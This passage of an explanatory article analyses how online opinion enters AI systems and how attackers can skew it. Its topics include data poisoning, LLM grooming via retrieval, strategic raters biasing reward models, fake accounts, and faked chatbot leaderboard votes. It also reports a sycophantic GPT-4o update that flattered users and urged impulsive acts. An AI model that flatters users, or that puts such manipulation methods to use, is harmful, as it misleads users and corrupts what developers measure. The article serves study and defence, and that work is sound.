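# How adversaries can steer AI systems that take their values from online opinion

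## What it means for an AI system to follow online opinion

An AI system that gives advice, drafts text or picks what people read next needs some standard for telling better outputs from worse ones. Its developers can write that standard down or have the system infer it from what people post, which answers they rate highly, how they vote, and what they click on and share. A *value signal* is any data from which an AI system infers what is good, wanted or acceptable. *Aggregated online opinion* is the average, ranking or vote count that software produces from many people's posts, ratings, clicks or articles. A system follows online opinion to the degree that a change in this aggregate changes what the system aims at.

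Most such signals come from places where a stranger can open an account and post, so anyone able to fake or organise enough activity there gains some influence over the system's aims. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, argued that researchers had largely overlooked this problem. He counts as manipulation any action that alters society's combined values so that the outcome better suits the person acting.

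### Why anyone would want one

Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) presents three arguments for such systems. The procedural argument holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and that a handful of engineers have no special right to choose for everyone. The abstention argument appeals to developers who would rather leave ethical questions to the public. The wise-crowd argument is that many views together may give better results than one. Baum notes that this last argument is in tension with the procedural one, which was meant to avoid choosing an ethical view in advance. Judging which results are better requires a standard, and using the crowd's own verdict as that standard would be circular, so anyone who relies on the wisdom of crowds has already chosen some ethical view.

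Posts and clicks also cover more languages and subjects than any survey could. They already exist, and a developer that runs a platform gets them almost free.

Then there is responsiveness. People's values change, and a system with fixed values falls behind. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, call the danger value lock-in: an assistant keeps pulling its user back towards views that no longer fit the world. In their mathematical model, a personal assistant holds an estimate $M$ of its user's values $V$ and updates it at each step by

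$$M(t+1) = (1-\lambda)\,M(t) + \lambda\,V(t).$$

A small $\lambda$ leaves the estimate stale, and the three Google DeepMind researchers favour more adaptive designs. The same rule gives a rough measure of how much adaptiveness helps an attacker. If somebody feeds in a false reading of $V$ for ten steps with $\lambda = 0.1$, the estimate moves about 65% of the way to the false value, and after ten more steps of true readings it is still about 23% of the way there. With $\lambda = 0.01$ it moves only about 10% of the way, but it follows real changes of opinion just as slowly.

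Democratic legitimacy is probably the most attractive argument for following public opinion, but it is the argument that fits online opinion worst. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes two ways to apply social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, to AI. On an "aggregationist" approach, the system collects people's ethical preferences and responds to them in real time. On a "democratic" approach, people settle on principles through voting, discussion and civic engagement, and the system then follows those principles. The case for legitimacy, that people live under rules they have endorsed and each person counts once, belongs to the democratic approach. Following live online opinion is aggregationist. Somebody who shares an angry post has not endorsed a principle, and may share many more posts the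 same day. Online opinion resembles a vote, but there is no register of voters to ensure that each person counts once.

Gabriel also doubts that aggregating preferences would work even if participants were honest. People's preferences are often inconsistent and change with the wording of a question, and impossibility theorems limit what any rule for combining them can achieve.

### An early design, and Baum's three questions

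Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a working version of the idea in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They considered a self-driving car that has lost its brakes and must hit one group of people or another. Their data came from Moral Machine, a public website that showed visitors two possible crashes at a time and asked which they preferred. The site had gathered 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people.

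The design turns each possible crash into a list $x$ of 23 numbers: how many elderly men, how many dogs, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and so on. For each voter $i$ the software then fits a matching list of weights $\beta_i$, chosen to make that voter's recorded answers as probable as possible. The model gives the probability that the voter prefers crash $x$ to crash $z$ as $\Phi(\beta_i \cdot (x - z))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a larger weighted difference means a surer choice. Next comes the summary of society, which is simply the mean of everybody's weights,

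$$\bar\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i .$$

In an emergency, the car computes $\bar\beta \cdot x$ for each available option and chooses the one with the highest value. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters under this averaged model, because any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, accepts the same winner.

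They also checked how much accuracy was lost by averaging. Across 3,000 test dilemmas, they compared the car's choice with the result of an election among the modelled voters. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure the accuracy of a computational shortcut, not whether the visitors had thought hard or whether each visitor was a separate person. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out, which is reasonable if people err independently. But organised voters all err in the same direction, so averaging doesn't cancel their errors.

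Any such design has to settle whose views count, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them. Baum calls these choices standing, measurement and aggregation. The car system gave standing to whoever visited a website, measured their views by making them choose between two crashes, and aggregated the answers with a plain mean. Baum's central point is that designers must make these choices themselves at the start. They cannot leave them to the public, because a vote on who may vote already needs a list of voters. Designers sometimes seem to make these choices without noticing. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who talked to it, which in effect gave standing only to them.

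A system's exposure to attack depends greatly on whose opinions it follows. Some of the same researchers applied the method to a Pittsburgh charity, 412 Food Rescue, to decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, so an outsider who wanted to influence the system would first have to become one of them.

### Four routes into a system's aims

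In 2024 Baum found few working AI systems with an explicit social choice procedure, and most of those were for research. Most commercial systems use no voting procedure. Kevin Baum (a different researcher) and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that work on value alignment tends to combine many people's views, but often implicitly or indirectly. Online opinion can enter an AI system through training text, retrieval, ratings and engagement.

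Training text is the slowest way for online opinion to reach an AI system. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns by predicting words in a huge body of text, and it picks up what writers praise and condemn along with grammar and facts. Anyone whose words enter that text can therefore add to the signal from which the model learns values. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages from the company's own crawler, and people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT. The *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), from SpacexAI, formerly xAI, lists posts from the social network X. Meta says on an undated transparency page that public content from its products helps its models "behave in a way that's aligned with people's expectations", which comes close to calling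 Facebook and Instagram posts a value signal.

SpacexAI skips the posts of X users who opt out, and Fortune (2025) reported that Meta offered European users an opt-out before it began training on their public posts and comments in May 2025. Opting out protects individual users but does not stop an organised campaign, because its members have good reason to stay in. Each person who opts out also slightly raises the share of posts that come from those who remain.

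Material posted online takes at least weeks to reach a released model through its training data. OpenAI's newest data for GPT-6 Astra dated from 6 August 2026 and the model reached the European market on 3 September, but the web crawl for it had stopped in May. SpacexAI collected data up to June for a model it released in August, though it says it keeps refining the model on newer data. *Data poisoning* means placing material in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The effect is hard to undo because the model absorbs a planted page into billions of numerical settings. A developer can delete the page from the next dataset, but to correct the existing model, it has to retrain the model or train it further to counteract the effect.

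With *retrieval*, the system looks up web pages or posts while it answers. Anyone who can publish something that the search will find can influence the answers, and the effect can appear within hours or less. Facebook's AI Mode composes answers from publicly shared posts, according to Creative Collaboration's *Meta’s Muse Spark AI search scrapes public Facebook posts* (2026), a blog item that relays a report in The Verge. According to techyes, X has told users that a private account keeps their posts from being used "to generate responses to user queries", which implies that public posts can be used this way. Planted material is comparatively easy to deal with, because once the operator removes or blocks the page, the next answer is free of it. Retrieval is most vulnerable where there is a *data void*, a topic with so little reliable coverage that poor sources dominate the search results.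 Publishing material online in bulk so that language models will absorb or cite it is called *LLM grooming*, and it can work through both retrieval and training text.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a developer trains a model to produce answers that people's ratings or choices favour. People compare or score sample answers, and the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people prefer. Its predictions then serve as the reward for training the main model. Tomašev and colleagues call RLHF arguably the most common approach to alignment, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes it as dominant but increasingly criticised. RLHF need not involve the online public, since a developer can hire raters, so who can influence the training depends on whose ratings the developer accepts.

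OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the model GPT-4o that added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Although nobody had attacked the system, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April 2025. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. User ratings of this kind change a model only when it is updated, and a developer can reverse their effect in about a day if it has kept the old version and notices the problem. This problem was hard to notice because small trials before the release had looked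 good, since users liked the new model.

A *recommender*, the software that orders a feed or queues the next video, maximises engagement. It predicts how likely each user is to click on, share or linger over each item, ranks items by those predictions, and learns from how users respond. Every tap from any account adds to the data it learns from, and the ranking can respond within hours or less. Engineers can remove fake clicks from the log once they find them, but by then real people have seen the promoted item, and their reactions to it are genuine data. Tomašev and colleagues cite research on recommenders that has measured such loops amplifying the preferences they started from. Chatbots can be subject to a weaker version of this loop. When OpenAI tries out a candidate model on a small group of users, it looks at "usage patterns" alongside thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side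 preferences, so engagement can influence which version everyone else receives.

According to their documents, OpenAI, SpacexAI and Meta have trained models on public posts or web pages, and OpenAI has also used user votes in the reward. None of the three describes live social media opinion as the main source of its models' values. OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it starts from the principles in its Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave, and uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach models how to apply them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes a spectrum from RLHF to written principles, and by OpenAI's own account its approach falls somewhere between the two. Anthropic also starts from written principles, in a document it calls a constitution.

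The public record is incomplete, however. European law requires developers to publish summaries of their training content, but Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* found that Google had answered only three of the six questions about sources. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the Dublin research group AIAL assessed 39 summaries, counted 20 as missing, and reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls. The summaries also don't show how much any source influenced a model's values. From this record, no major developer is known to run a system whose values come mainly from live online opinion, though several use such opinion to an unknown extent.

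### Two attacks: faking the measurement and changing minds

An attacker can either make the system misread people's opinions or change the opinions themselves, which the system then reads correctly. Baum covers both, noting that an intruder may add, remove or alter votes and that a propagandist may alter the values the votes express.

Attackers usually fake the measurement by inventing people. A *bot* is an account run wholly or partly by software. In a *Sybil attack*, an attacker creates many false identities to gain influence over a system, and may run them by hand or with bots. *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour* refers to accounts that work together to mislead others about who they are. Baum adds that if AI systems ever gained a vote, an attacker could create voters by copying software onto new hardware.

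An *influence operation*, an organised effort to change public debate, usually while hiding who is behind it, can change people's minds. If it uses fake accounts, it can also distort the count of opinions directly. For example, ten thousand fake accounts that praise a policy inflate the count of its supporters immediately. If they also persuade real readers, the count stays inflated after the platform deletes the fake accounts.

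To defend against invented people, a platform can try *anomaly detection*, which looks for unusual patterns in accounts, timing or content, or *provenance weighting*, which gives an item more or less influence depending on who produced it and how that is known. Neither helps much once an adversary has persuaded real people, because the system is then measuring their views accurately. It is also not obvious that anything has gone wrong. Baum points out that ethics teaching changes people's values too, and that most of us think this is good. Separating good influence from bad requires an ethical standard, which cannot come from the public's combined values because the influence has already changed them.

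Tactical voting falls between the two, because a real person with one legitimate vote misreports a preference to get a better result. A voting rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by doing this, and theorists have shown that few such rules exist.

The AI system may itself do some of the persuading. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, given basic demographic information about the other person, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. Their model includes the resulting feedback loop, in which the assistant's estimate of a user's values pulls the user's actual values towards it. If a false estimate enters this loop, the user's values shift partway towards it, and later accurate measurements will reflect that shift.

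### False facts and shifted values

A journalist can check a planted claim that a minister took a bribe, but there is no comparable way to check a planted attitude that bribery isn't serious. Gabriel draws on the philosophical distinction between facts and values: no study of what people do or believe can establish what they ought to do, because people may be mistaken. Nobody can make an AI system ethical just by training it on people's existing choices, even if the data is clean.

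The boundary between giving a system false facts and changing its values is less clear in practice. False facts can change a system's advice without changing its values. For example, a model that reads invented crime figures about a group may recommend harsher treatment of that group out of the same concern for safety it had before. A faked vote is also, strictly, a false fact about values, because it misreports how many people hold them. An honest poll could in principle expose the fake, which is one more reason to distinguish faking a measurement of opinion from changing people's minds.

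Values are also hard to infer from what people write. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that when researchers ask people to state their values in free text, the answers are often full of slogans such as "Abolish the Police" or "Family Values". A slogan may signal loyalty to a side or stand for a worked-out position on public safety or child welfare, and the text alone does not show which. Allowing free-text answers also leaves the method vulnerable to lobbying by third parties. Even agreement can be misleading. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found that people who all endorse truthfulness define it in conflicting ways.

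Most published evidence on manipulation concerns facts, rankings or tone, partly because testers can score those. When a chatbot repeats a planted falsehood in an experiment, this proves that outsiders can reach the system by that route, but leaves open whether the same effort would change its judgement of what is right. A model can check a false date against many independent sources, but on a contested moral question it may have little to go on besides the volume of opinion on each side, which an attacker can buy.

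## What voting theory and statistics prove about manipulation

Suppose a system reads $N$ genuine posts about a policy, and a share $p$ of them favour it. An attacker who can only add posts wants the measured share to reach $t$. After $F$ fake favourable posts the share is $(pN+F)/(N+F)$, and setting this equal to $t$ gives

$$F = \frac{N(t-p)}{1-t}.$$

With 10,000 genuine posts, 40% of them in favour, an attacker needs 2,000 fakes to reach 50%, a sixth of the new total. Reaching 60% takes 5,000 and reaching 90% takes 50,000, so making a minority view look like an even split takes far fewer fakes than making it look like a consensus. Close questions need the fewest, and going from 49% to 50% takes only 200. The number of fakes needed also grows in proportion to the number of genuine posts, $N$. On an obscure subject with 50 genuine posts, ten fakes lift 40% to 50%, which is why a data void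 is such an easy target.

Persuading a real opponent shifts the result more than inventing a supporter, because it both adds a supporter and removes an opponent. In the same example, 1,000 converts have the same effect as 2,000 fake supporters.

The arithmetic is the same whether people vote on a fact or a value, but it applies only to systems that count votes. A language model trained on posts never computes $p$, so the formula cannot predict how far its judgements would move.

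### Means, medians and the breakdown point

Many value signals are scores, and the choice of average affects how far one fake score can move the result. Suppose nine residents suggest how many dollars a month their city should spend per person on parks, and their answers are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90. The mean and the median (the middle answer) are both 50. If a fake tenth resident answers 10,000, the mean jumps to 1,045, but the median rises only to 55. The median would also be 55 if the fake answer were 100 or a million.

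Statisticians describe this difference with the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. For a mean of $n$ answers it is one in $n$, and for a median it is about half. In the parks example, the attacker would need nine fake answers, one for every real resident, to push the median beyond the range of genuine answers.

That protection is more limited than it sounds. On a five-star scale nobody can enter 10,000, so the mean is already fairly safe from a few extreme scores. The median can also move a long way without breaking down. If an attacker adds $F$ top scores to $N$ genuine ones, the new median is the $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+F/N)$ quantile of the genuine scores. With 2,000 fakes and 10,000 genuine scores, that is the 60th percentile. Where most people hold middling views, the 60th percentile is close to the 50th, so the median changes little.

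When opinion splits into two camps, the median and the 60th percentile may fall in different camps. If a vote against the policy counts as 0 and a vote for it as 1, the median is the majority's answer. With 40% support among 10,000 real voters, 2,000 fake votes in favor produce a tie and one more moves the median from 0 to 1, while the mean rises only from 0.40 to about 0.50. The median is therefore more fragile than the mean on a close yes-or-no question. An attacker who can open accounts at will also has no reason to stop at a small share, and one who controls more than half of the accounts can choose the median.

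### Real voters who misreport

Genuine voters can also distort a result by voting tactically. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this possibility is almost unavoidable. Their theorem covers any rule that picks a single winner from voters' rankings of the options without using chance. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, then either one fixed voter always gets their favourite or a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

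If any of those conditions fails, voters may have nothing to gain by lying. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, since a vote for the side you like less can only help that side. The median is strategyproof when the options lie along a line and everyone prefers outcomes closer to their own ideal. A resident who wants to spend 70 on parks when the median is 50 gains nothing by answering 10,000, because 70 is already above the median, and an answer below 50 could only lower it. If the city used the mean, the same resident could bring the result closer to 70 by exaggerating.

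The theorem proves that an opportunity to manipulate exists somewhere, but not how often such opportunities arise or whether a voter would know enough to spot one. Strategyproofness also doesn't protect against fake voters. In a majority vote between two options, nobody gains by lying, but if 40% of 10,000 voters support an option, adding 2,000 fake voters who support it produces a tie.

### Why reward models behave like a Borda count

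The usual way to turn people's choices into a reward model is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer $a$ a score $u(a)$ and takes the probability that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ to be

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}}.$$

Options with equal scores are equally likely to win, and an option with a one-point lead has about a 73% chance of winning. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

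The model assumes one underlying set of scores plus some noise, but real raters disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when a developer pools their choices anyway, the fitted scores rank the answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that orders options by how often, on average, voters prefer them to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any answer any score. The result holds because the best fit makes each answer's predicted average win rate match the observed one, and an answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate.

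Voting theorists have long known that a Borda count can reward misreporting. For example, suppose three raters prefer answer B to A, two prefer A to B, and all five think C is the worst. B wins if everyone reports honestly, but the two who prefer A can make A win by ranking C above B.

| Answer | Average win rate, honest ratings | Average win rate after two raters misreport |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% |
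| B | 80% | 60% |
| C | 0% | 20% |

A now beats B even though the majority prefers B and the two raters never lied about A. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) argued that public chatbot rankings built on Bradley-Terry would have the same weakness, and its tests on real votes confirmed this.

A Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would slightly rather not see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which badly hurts the few who need it, even though nobody has manipulated the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover average strength of feeling from comparisons alone. They add that catering to whoever has the most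 extreme preferences could be dangerous. Giving stronger preferences more weight also gives raters a reason to exaggerate.

### What one strategic rater can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that try to estimate how strongly raters hold their preferences. In its model, each of $k$ raters attaches a weight to each feature of an answer, and the benefit a rater gets from an answer is the weighted sum of its features. The training method infers each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons, then looks for the behaviour with the highest average benefit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, perfectly consistent choices imply strong preferences, so raters can exaggerate their preferences by making their choices perfectly consistent.

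One example has only two raters and two features, brevity and warmth. Answer A scores ½ on both, and answer B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. One rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. If both are honest, A gives a total benefit of 1 and B gives ¾, so the method picks A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A's apparent total drops to ½ while B's stays at ¾, so the method picks B. The first rater's actual benefit rises from ½ to ¾, and the other's falls from ½ to 0.

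Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that a single rater among $k$ can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In the proof, one rater claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody actually cares about, and the method selects an answer that is full of this feature and has almost nothing anybody wants. The construction depends on the other raters having preferences so mild that one rater at full strength outweighs all of them together. Rescaling every rater's weights to the same overall size would block this construction when there are more than two raters, though the pretended dislike of warmth would still work. The proof therefore shows what one rater could do in an unfavourable case, not what one rater usually does.

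Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, any strategyproof training method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit, where $k$ is the number of raters. Their argument treats answers as candidates and raters as voters, which makes a strategyproof training method a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, the method must then let one fixed rater decide or always choose between the same two answers (or, if it uses chance, mix rules of these kinds). Suppose one rater decides, and that rater's favourite answer is worthless to everyone else, while a second answer is everyone else's favourite and almost as good for the deciding rater. The method then delivers a total benefit of 1 when nearly $k$ was available, which with 20 raters is about a twentieth of the optimum.

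Their way around this is an algorithm called the pessimistic median. It estimates each rater's weights and puts a margin of error around each estimate. Then it takes the median weight for each feature separately, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable values within those margins. Honesty is nearly optimal because, in their setting, all that matters about a median weight is whether it is positive or negative. A rater who agrees with the median about warmth has nothing to correct, and a rater who disagrees cannot change its sign by exaggerating. Errors in the estimates leave some room for gain, but it shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons from each rater. The shortfall from the best possible behaviour is at most of the order of

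$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving aside constants, logarithms and how well the data cover the relevant behaviour. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. To keep the second term steady, a developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each.

The guarantee holds only if benefits are weighted sums of known features, the comparisons cover the full range of things the model might do, and the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. The last assumption seems the hardest to accept, since a warmer answer is often a more flattering one too. The theorem also compares honesty with lying for only one rater while everyone else's data stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a person who controls most of the rater accounts and therefore the median.

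In a more recent analysis, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion about ordinary RLHF. They also assume weighted sums of fixed features, and they suppose that the questions in use resemble those in training. They proved that pooled RLHF then has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as a lottery that picks a rater at random for each question and follows that rater's choice. If raters answer consistently, nobody gains by lying in such a lottery, because a rater who is picked wants the system to follow their real opinion. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not rule this out, because the lottery uses chance.

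This is compatible with the Borda result because the two concern different uses of the scores. In the analysis by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the model gives each answer with its fitted probability, so rival camps each get a share. If a developer instead trains the model to give the top-scoring answer every time, an answer with only a small lead becomes the only one given, and the five-rater example above shows how a minority can obtain that lead. Actual systems probably fall somewhere between the two.

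In theory, the lottery can also do very badly when a small group has strong preferences and a large majority has weak opposing ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not find that pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and the lottery lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare. These results give some reason not to treat the worst-case bounds as forecasts.

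The lottery result means that an attacker who supplies 5% of the labels in effect decides 5% of the answers. Lying about their preferences does not increase that share, but opening more accounts does. As Wojtowicz and colleagues point out, developers already distribute influence by choosing who enters the labelling pool. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats data collection as a design problem in its own right, where the platform must choose incentives, sampling and aggregation rules that resist manipulation.

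### Counting people without knowing who they are

*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) shows how much a voting rule must give up to be immune to duplicate accounts. Bonifacio and Fioravanti require that nobody gains by casting the same ballot repeatedly and that nobody is worse off for having voted. Suppose Ana votes, then votes again under another name. The new outcome is no better for her, because repeating a ballot never helps. It is also no worse for her, because the second "voter" has the same preferences and voting never hurts. If her ranking has no ties, the outcome must be the same as before.

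The same argument applies to every further copy of a ballot, so under such a rule a million identical ballots have the same effect as one. The outcome can depend on which opinions are present but not on how many people hold them. Bonifacio and Fioravanti proved that no rule of this kind can treat all options alike if it doesn't use chance and people may rank the options in any order. They also describe an earlier result by Vincent Conitzer on rules that do use chance, treat all voters and all options alike, and withstand even duplicates with differing ballots. Such a rule either picks an option at random or draws two at random and picks the one that every voter prefers, tossing a coin if the voters disagree. No majority rule meets these requirements, so a system that is meant to follow the majority needs some idea of how many people are behind the accounts.

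A rough estimate of how many votes are fake may be enough if the system favours the status quo. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, study a rule that adds imaginary votes for the status quo. In the opening example, the operator might suspect that up to 2,000 of the 12,000 votes are fake and add 2,000 imaginary votes against the policy. The policy then loses by 6,000 votes to 8,000, even with 2,000 fake votes added to its 4,000 real ones. If slightly more than half of the 10,000 real voters had favoured the policy, it would have passed, as it should, because the fake votes for it would have offset the imaginary votes against it.

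The drawback is that fakes can now block change. If the 2,000 fakes vote against the policy, it needs more than 70% of real voters to pass. More generally, if a share $\sigma$ of the votes may be fake, a proposal needs more than $(1+\sigma)/2$ of all votes cast. Once $\sigma$ reaches a third, real voters cannot pass it even if they are unanimous. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) gives the same limit of one third. Slow updating in the model by Tomašev and colleagues involves much the same trade-off.

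Fake voters have more influence when real voters abstain. Meir and colleagues give an example with three real voters who all prefer the status quo and two fakes who want change. If two of the real voters abstain, the fakes win by two to one. That would clear a 60% threshold, so the safety margin has to allow for abstention as well as fakes. Most people never post about most subjects, so online opinion resembles this example more than it resembles an election with full turnout.

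These results all assume a limit on the number of fake accounts, which is hard to establish. *The Sybil Attack* considers a network in which participants know each other only through messages and no central authority vouches for anyone. In such a network, the only direct way to prove that two accounts belong to different parties is to have them do something that one party could not do alone. For example, a participant might require every newcomer to solve a puzzle that takes a minute of computing.

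If all newcomers must solve a computational puzzle at the same time, an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as a hundred people. If they can solve it at different times, the attacker can reuse the same machine and exceed that limit. One ordinary computer solving one-minute puzzles could open 1,440 accounts a day. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help much either. If admission takes $q$ vouchers, an attacker with $q$ accepted accounts can admit as many more as they like. Douceur concluded that tests that demand resources work only if everyone has nearly equal resources and is tested at once, and that neither condition is realistic in a large system.

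The alternative is a trusted authority that issues one identity to each person. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that the authority does this. Proof-of-personhood schemes and trust networks are attempts to solve this problem.

Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, whereas a social media platform has an operator who could demand identity documents. An operator who accepts any working email address has largely given up that advantage, and creating a fake account then requires little more than getting an email address and signing up.

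### The price of an account and the number of attackers

If a fake account costs $c$ to create and keep running, the attack in the opening example costs $2{,}000c$ when each account posts once. The value of $c$ depends on what the platform checks at sign-up and how quickly it removes suspicious accounts, so no theorem can give it. If moderators delete half the fakes before the AI system reads the posts, the attacker has to make 4,000. If the system counts posts rather than people, 100 accounts that post 20 times each are enough.

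The theorems also don't predict how many attackers there will be. The strategyproofness results consider one rater at a time, and the opening formula assumes a single attacker, but a contested issue may draw campaigns on both sides. If supporters and opponents of the policy each add 2,000 fake posts, the measured share rises only from 40% to about 43%. But when equal campaigns are large enough, the measured share barely depends on the genuine posts. If each side adds 50,000 fakes, the measured share is 49%, and it would still be 47% if only a fifth of the genuine posts were in favour.

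## Experiments with planted votes, feedback and documents

Real people respond to fake posts, and field experiments have measured how much. The calculation that 2,000 fake posts can turn 40% support into a tie leaves out this response. Experiments on language models similarly measure how much planted ratings or documents change what a trained model does.

### People follow an early vote

The best-known experiment studied human readers. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor used 101,281 comments on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. For five months they gave randomly chosen comments an initial upvote or downvote and left the others alone. A planted upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. Planted downvotes attracted more downvotes, but they also prompted other readers to upvote the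 comment, and the two effects cancelled out.

An early upvote might change what people think of a comment, or it might just bring out voters who would have liked it anyway. The researchers compared the two explanations by following the same users over time. In a blog post about the results, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, Taylor (2013) wrote that the planted votes drew more people into voting but not noticeably different kinds of people. The share of upvotes changed within groups of users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

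According to MIT News, this herding appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news. Matthew Jackson, an economist at Stanford, asked whether the difference depended on how subjective or emotional a subject is. If so, votes on moral and political questions would be easier to influence than votes on technical ones. The list fits that idea only loosely, since "fun" is also highly subjective.

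Duncan Watts of Microsoft Research wondered whether the tendency towards positive votes was specific to the site. A similar experiment on Reddit suggests that the site does matter. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) sampled 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, planted one upvote or downvote on each of about two-thirds of them, and checked the scores four days later. Excluding the planted votes, upvoted posts scored 11% higher on average than untouched ones, and downvoted posts 5% lower. For comments, an upvote made no clear difference to the average score, while a downvote cut it by 37%.

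These averages are not very reliable because a few very popular items dominate them. Still, they show no sign of the correction that Muchnik and colleagues saw after a downvote. One possible reason is that Reddit sorts by score, so a downvote hides a comment from people who might have corrected it, whereas the earlier site ordered comments by time. Glenski and Weninger also checked whether Reddit had blocked or ignored their automated votes and concluded that it had counted them all.

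Votes also affect how much people write, which matters for systems that learn from text. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) describe a 2022 experiment on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They upvoted randomly chosen new questions and tracked 22,856 askers, including a control group. Within four weeks, 28.8% of those who received a planted upvote had asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the control group, and 18.4% had answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3%. An upvote makes a question more visible, so its author is more likely to get an answer, and this seems to explain much of the increase in answering others' questions.

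Stack Overflow belongs to a network that contributed about 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia to The Pile, a widely used training collection. Wachs and colleagues later deleted the accounts they had voted from, which removed the votes but not what people had written after receiving them. An attacker who rewarded only one side of a dispute could in principle increase that side's share of training text in the same way, though the effect in this experiment was about two percentage points on a technical site.

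A second planted upvote added nothing to the effect of the first. Stony Brook University described a similar pattern in experiments published in 2014 by Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues, in which larger initial boosts to funding appeals, reviews and petitions led to no more later success than smaller ones. If this pattern holds generally, an attacker gains more by planting one vote on each of many items than by planting many votes on one item.

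People seem much less ready to sign a political petition than to click on a voting arrow. In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (2016), van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues posted 400 petitions on Change.org, each asking a US state to raise a tax in order to reduce inequality. Each petition started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from students and staff who supported it. Leaving aside people who signed several of the petitions, those that started with 5 signatures attracted an average of 0.47 more, and those that started with 59 attracted 0.81. That is about one extra signature for every 150 planted, so at the same rate 2,000 planted signatures would bring in about 13 others. But the petitions were unpopular, and none had enough planted signatures to reach the site's list of popular petitions. A larger campaign might gain more by getting a petition onto that list, where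 more people would see it.

### Votes that rank chatbots

LMArena is a public site where visitors ask two unnamed chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. The site ranks the models with Bradley-Terry scores, so its rankings share the weaknesses of a Borda count. Fleisig and colleagues measured those weaknesses on a published set of about 100,000 votes covering 55 models. For ethical reasons, they added votes to a copy of the data rather than to the live site, then recomputed the ranking.

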